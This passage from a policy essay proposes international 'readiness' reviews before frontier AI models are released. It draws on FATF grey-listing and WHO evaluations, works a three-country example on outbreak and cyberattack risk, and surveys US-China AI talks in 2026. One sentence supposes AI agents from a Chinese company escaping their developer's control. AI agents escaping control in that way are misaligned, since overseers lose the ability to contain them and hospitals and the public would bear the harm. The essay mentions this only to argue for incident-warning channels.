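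The FATF imposes no official sanctions on grey-listed countries, as U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) explains, but banks and investors react anyway. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), also found a large fall. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites an average fall of 7.6% of GDP, apparently from the same paper, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

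U4 Helpdesk concludes that grey-listing has driven successful reforms. At least ten countries left the list between October 2025 and October 2026, including Nigeria and South Africa, which had completed their action plans (FATF, 2025). Inspectors confirmed reforms in Algeria and Namibia in person before the FATF removed them too (FATF, 2026). The pressure doesn't work on every country. The FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Iran and North Korea have little access to international banking left to lose. Completing a plan is also better evidence that a government changed its laws and agencies than that money laundering fell.

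A full evaluation takes up to 18 months, during which the hacking tasks in the earlier calculation would become about 14 times as long. A readiness review would therefore have to assess slow-changing and fast-changing conditions separately. Assessors could examine laws, budgets and emergency powers every few years, and smaller teams could run unannounced exercises every few months.

### An international inspectorate

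WHO and the FATF both borrow most of their assessors from governments. An international inspectorate would employ its own inspectors, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does to check nuclear material. Inspectors who moved from country to country would learn to recognise a staged exercise, and they wouldn't go back to jobs at a ministry with an interest in the result.

The inspectorate would need only about 240 people for a team of five to spend three months on each of 190 countries every year. For work as large as the hospital criterion, which requires visits to 93 hospitals, they would have to rely on national agencies and repeat only some of the visits themselves. Getting permission to enter hospitals, water companies and laboratories would be much harder than hiring the staff, because it would probably take a treaty that governments would have to keep honouring.

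Until then, peer review seems most practical, with assessors chosen the way the FATF chooses them and countries that fall short given the kind of help the WHO offers. Someone must still decide how many countries have to pass, whoever judges them.

### An example with three countries

Suppose that country X has 50 million people, Y has 30 million and Z has 20 million. X and Y have passed the tests for a new model, and Z has failed.

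| Who must be ready | Does the gate open? | Result for a pathogen | Result for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | Not until Z is ready | All three are better protected, but they wait for Z | X and Y wait because of a risk that falls mainly on Z |
| Countries with two-thirds of the people | Yes, because X and Y have 80% | An outbreak in Z can overwhelm X and Y | Z suffers most of the attacks after losing the vote |
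| Only countries where the developer releases the model | Yes, in X and Y | Much the same, although attackers in Z find the model harder to get | Criminals in X can attack Z, whose defenders don't have the model |

The earlier outbreak doubled every five days and reached 2,400 infections by day 15. If it started in Z, and Z took 45 days instead of 15 to complete its first response, 153,600 people would have caught the disease by day 45. If one in 1,000 of them had meanwhile travelled to X, X would have received about 154 infected visitors, compared with two or three if Z had been ready. X's own good preparation would not be enough if its health service could trace the contacts of only 20 visitors at once.

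This is the weakest-link problem, in which the least prepared country determines everyone's exposure. A majority rule doesn't address it, because a pathogen is just as dangerous when 80% of people live in countries that have passed. Releasing the model only in X and Y helps a little, but an attacker in X could still buy DNA from a careless supplier in Z, and an outbreak would grow fastest in Z wherever it started.

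Only requiring all three countries to be ready addresses this, but that requirement can be narrower than a full readiness test. X and Y depend on Z to screen DNA orders and to notice and report an outbreak. They would have less reason to wait for filters in Z's hospitals, which mostly protect Z's own patients.

Cyberattacks are different because X's hospitals are nearly as safe as before when Z's are unready. Suppose that the chance of a break-in after each new flaw is about 2% for a hospital in X and 59% for one in Z, as in the earlier examples of fast and slow patching. A criminal gang would earn more by attacking Z unless hospitals in X paid ransoms about 30 times as large. Strong defences in X and Y could even make matters worse for Z by sending attackers there. (The separation isn't complete, since a hospital in X may buy software from a company in Z whose systems are easy to enter.)

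For cyberattacks, a readiness judgment should cover every country where victims could live, including those where the developer doesn't release the model. If the model is released in country X but not in country Z, an attacker in X can use it against a hospital in Z over the internet, while Z's security teams can't use it to find their own flaws first. At the least, the developer should give vetted defenders in Z the model before releasing it in X, and keep blocking attacks by its customers while Z catches up.

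### Secrecy, vetoes, money and bad faith

An enemy could use a readiness report to choose where to attack. The FATF treats everything a country submits as confidential and checks that none of it appears in the published report. AI reviewers could similarly publish a rating for each area and the government's deadline for fixing each problem, but share the names of failing hospitals only with the government. Secrecy protects some weaknesses better than others. An attacker with a good model can find an unpatched server by scanning the internet, even if no report mentions it, but probably can't discover that a stockpile of respirators is empty. Publishing less also makes the assessors' work harder to check, as with DNA suppliers.

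Governments might object even more to the assessors than to the report. The United States would be unlikely to invite a Chinese official to test its hospital networks, and China would be as unlikely to invite an American. Each government could exclude a few countries in advance, so that Brazilian or Swiss experts did the work instead. The number of exclusions would need a limit, or each government would end up with assessors only from friendly countries.

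Requiring every country to be ready gives any unready country a veto, much like the one Suffolk County had over the Shoreham nuclear plant. The FATF's rules solve part of this problem. If a government stops cooperating, assessors can finish the report with the information they have, and a country that refuses to take part or to publish its report can face special review. However, the FATF's pressure works because the country that fails bears the consequences. Under a readiness gate, one country's failure would delay the model for everyone waiting for it, so a government that wants to hurt a rival's AI industry would have a reason to fail.

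A deadline would limit a government's power to block a release. Suppose Z had a year to prepare. If its government accepted inspectors and money but needed longer, the developer would have to wait another six months. If it turned them away, Z's result would no longer count after the year ended, and the developer could release the model elsewhere with stronger safeguards. The government's decision would then expose people in Z to a risk they hadn't accepted. That is a poor outcome, but a permanent veto would let any government stop any model.

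Z may be unready only because it is poor. Its people would bear a risk that foreign companies created, and most of the profits would go elsewhere. The FATF usually gives the least developed countries two years to fix their main problems instead of one. It also gives priority to its own members, rich countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in cash and bank deposits, because problems in a small financial system do less damage abroad. That reasoning doesn't apply to pathogens, because an outbreak that starts in a country with a small financial system can still spread abroad.

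Even with extra time, Z would lack the money for a laboratory, so somebody else has to pay. A developer may find that cheaper than waiting. In an invented example, a new model would earn $200 million a month, so a six-month delay would cost $1.2 billion in revenue, and the developer could avoid it by spending $150 million on laboratories and DNA screening in Z. Even with that money, Z might not be able to train staff within six months. The payments should go through a public fund, so that the developer isn't paying the people who decide whether Z has passed. Z shouldn't face a grey list for AI that drives investors away, because it would then have even less money for its defences.

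Rivals on a review team might also score in bad faith. Suppose five assessors give a country 72, 74, 75, 76 and 10, and the pass mark is 70. The mean is 61.4, so one hostile assessor has failed a country that the other four would pass. The median is 74, and no single assessor could push it below 72 by changing their score. Three assessors acting together could still decide the result, so the FATF's practice of adding reviewers from other countries is worth copying. Measurements leave less room for dishonesty than opinions do. A hostile assessor can call a hospital's security culture weak, but would find it harder to dispute a recording of its staff restoring patient records in 31 hours.

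### The United States, China and other countries

A system that covered every country would need the United States and China to take part. Their governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held another dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). The White House announced these steps, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment.

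The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It would cover the risks and benefits of AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

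A channel for reporting incidents between countries could help defenders even if those countries never agreed on readiness. If a Chinese company's agents escaped and the United States heard within an hour instead of a week, American hospitals could disconnect their most fragile systems sooner. But warning a rival about an incident is a much smaller step than letting its officials help decide whether a country has met a readiness standard.

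Neither government wants to wait for the other. Trump argues that a slowdown would let China catch up. In his September essay, Amodei called for coordination with China but wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesperson said such talk would only disrupt global governance of AI. Chinese officials would probably see a readiness criterion from American companies the same way, especially if those companies were ahead and the criterion held back everyone behind them.

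The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that distrust is so damaging to a pause because each side would have to give up an advantage now without being able to confirm that its rival had done the same. Nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. According to the article, measures such as crisis communication and human control over lethal force are more promising because they benefit whoever adopts them, whatever a rival does.

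A readiness criterion involves both building defences and holding back models until those defences are ready. Faster patching and better laboratories protect a country even if its rivals do nothing, and inspectors can visit a hospital or a stockpile far more easily than they can search a data centre for a secret training run. Holding back a model until other countries are ready requires trust that governments lack. They could therefore start reviewing one another's defences before they agree to hold back any model based on the results.

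The Australian article suggests that middle powers, which can't enforce a pause, could draft rules that the United States and China wouldn't accept from each other. Britain has reportedly been pushing for an AI compact in the G20, which includes both countries. The G20 would be a good place to negotiate who pays for preparation, but few of the poorest countries belong to it, and they would need their own seats when governments decide what counts as ready.

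WHO's evaluations of countries' defences against disease began with six volunteers. Participants at a White House meeting in September 2014 called for an independent assessment, and Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, the United Kingdom and Ukraine offered to test it. WHO approved the standard version 17 months later and had evaluated 52 countries by July 2017. A few governments could test a readiness review for AI in the same way, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on one.
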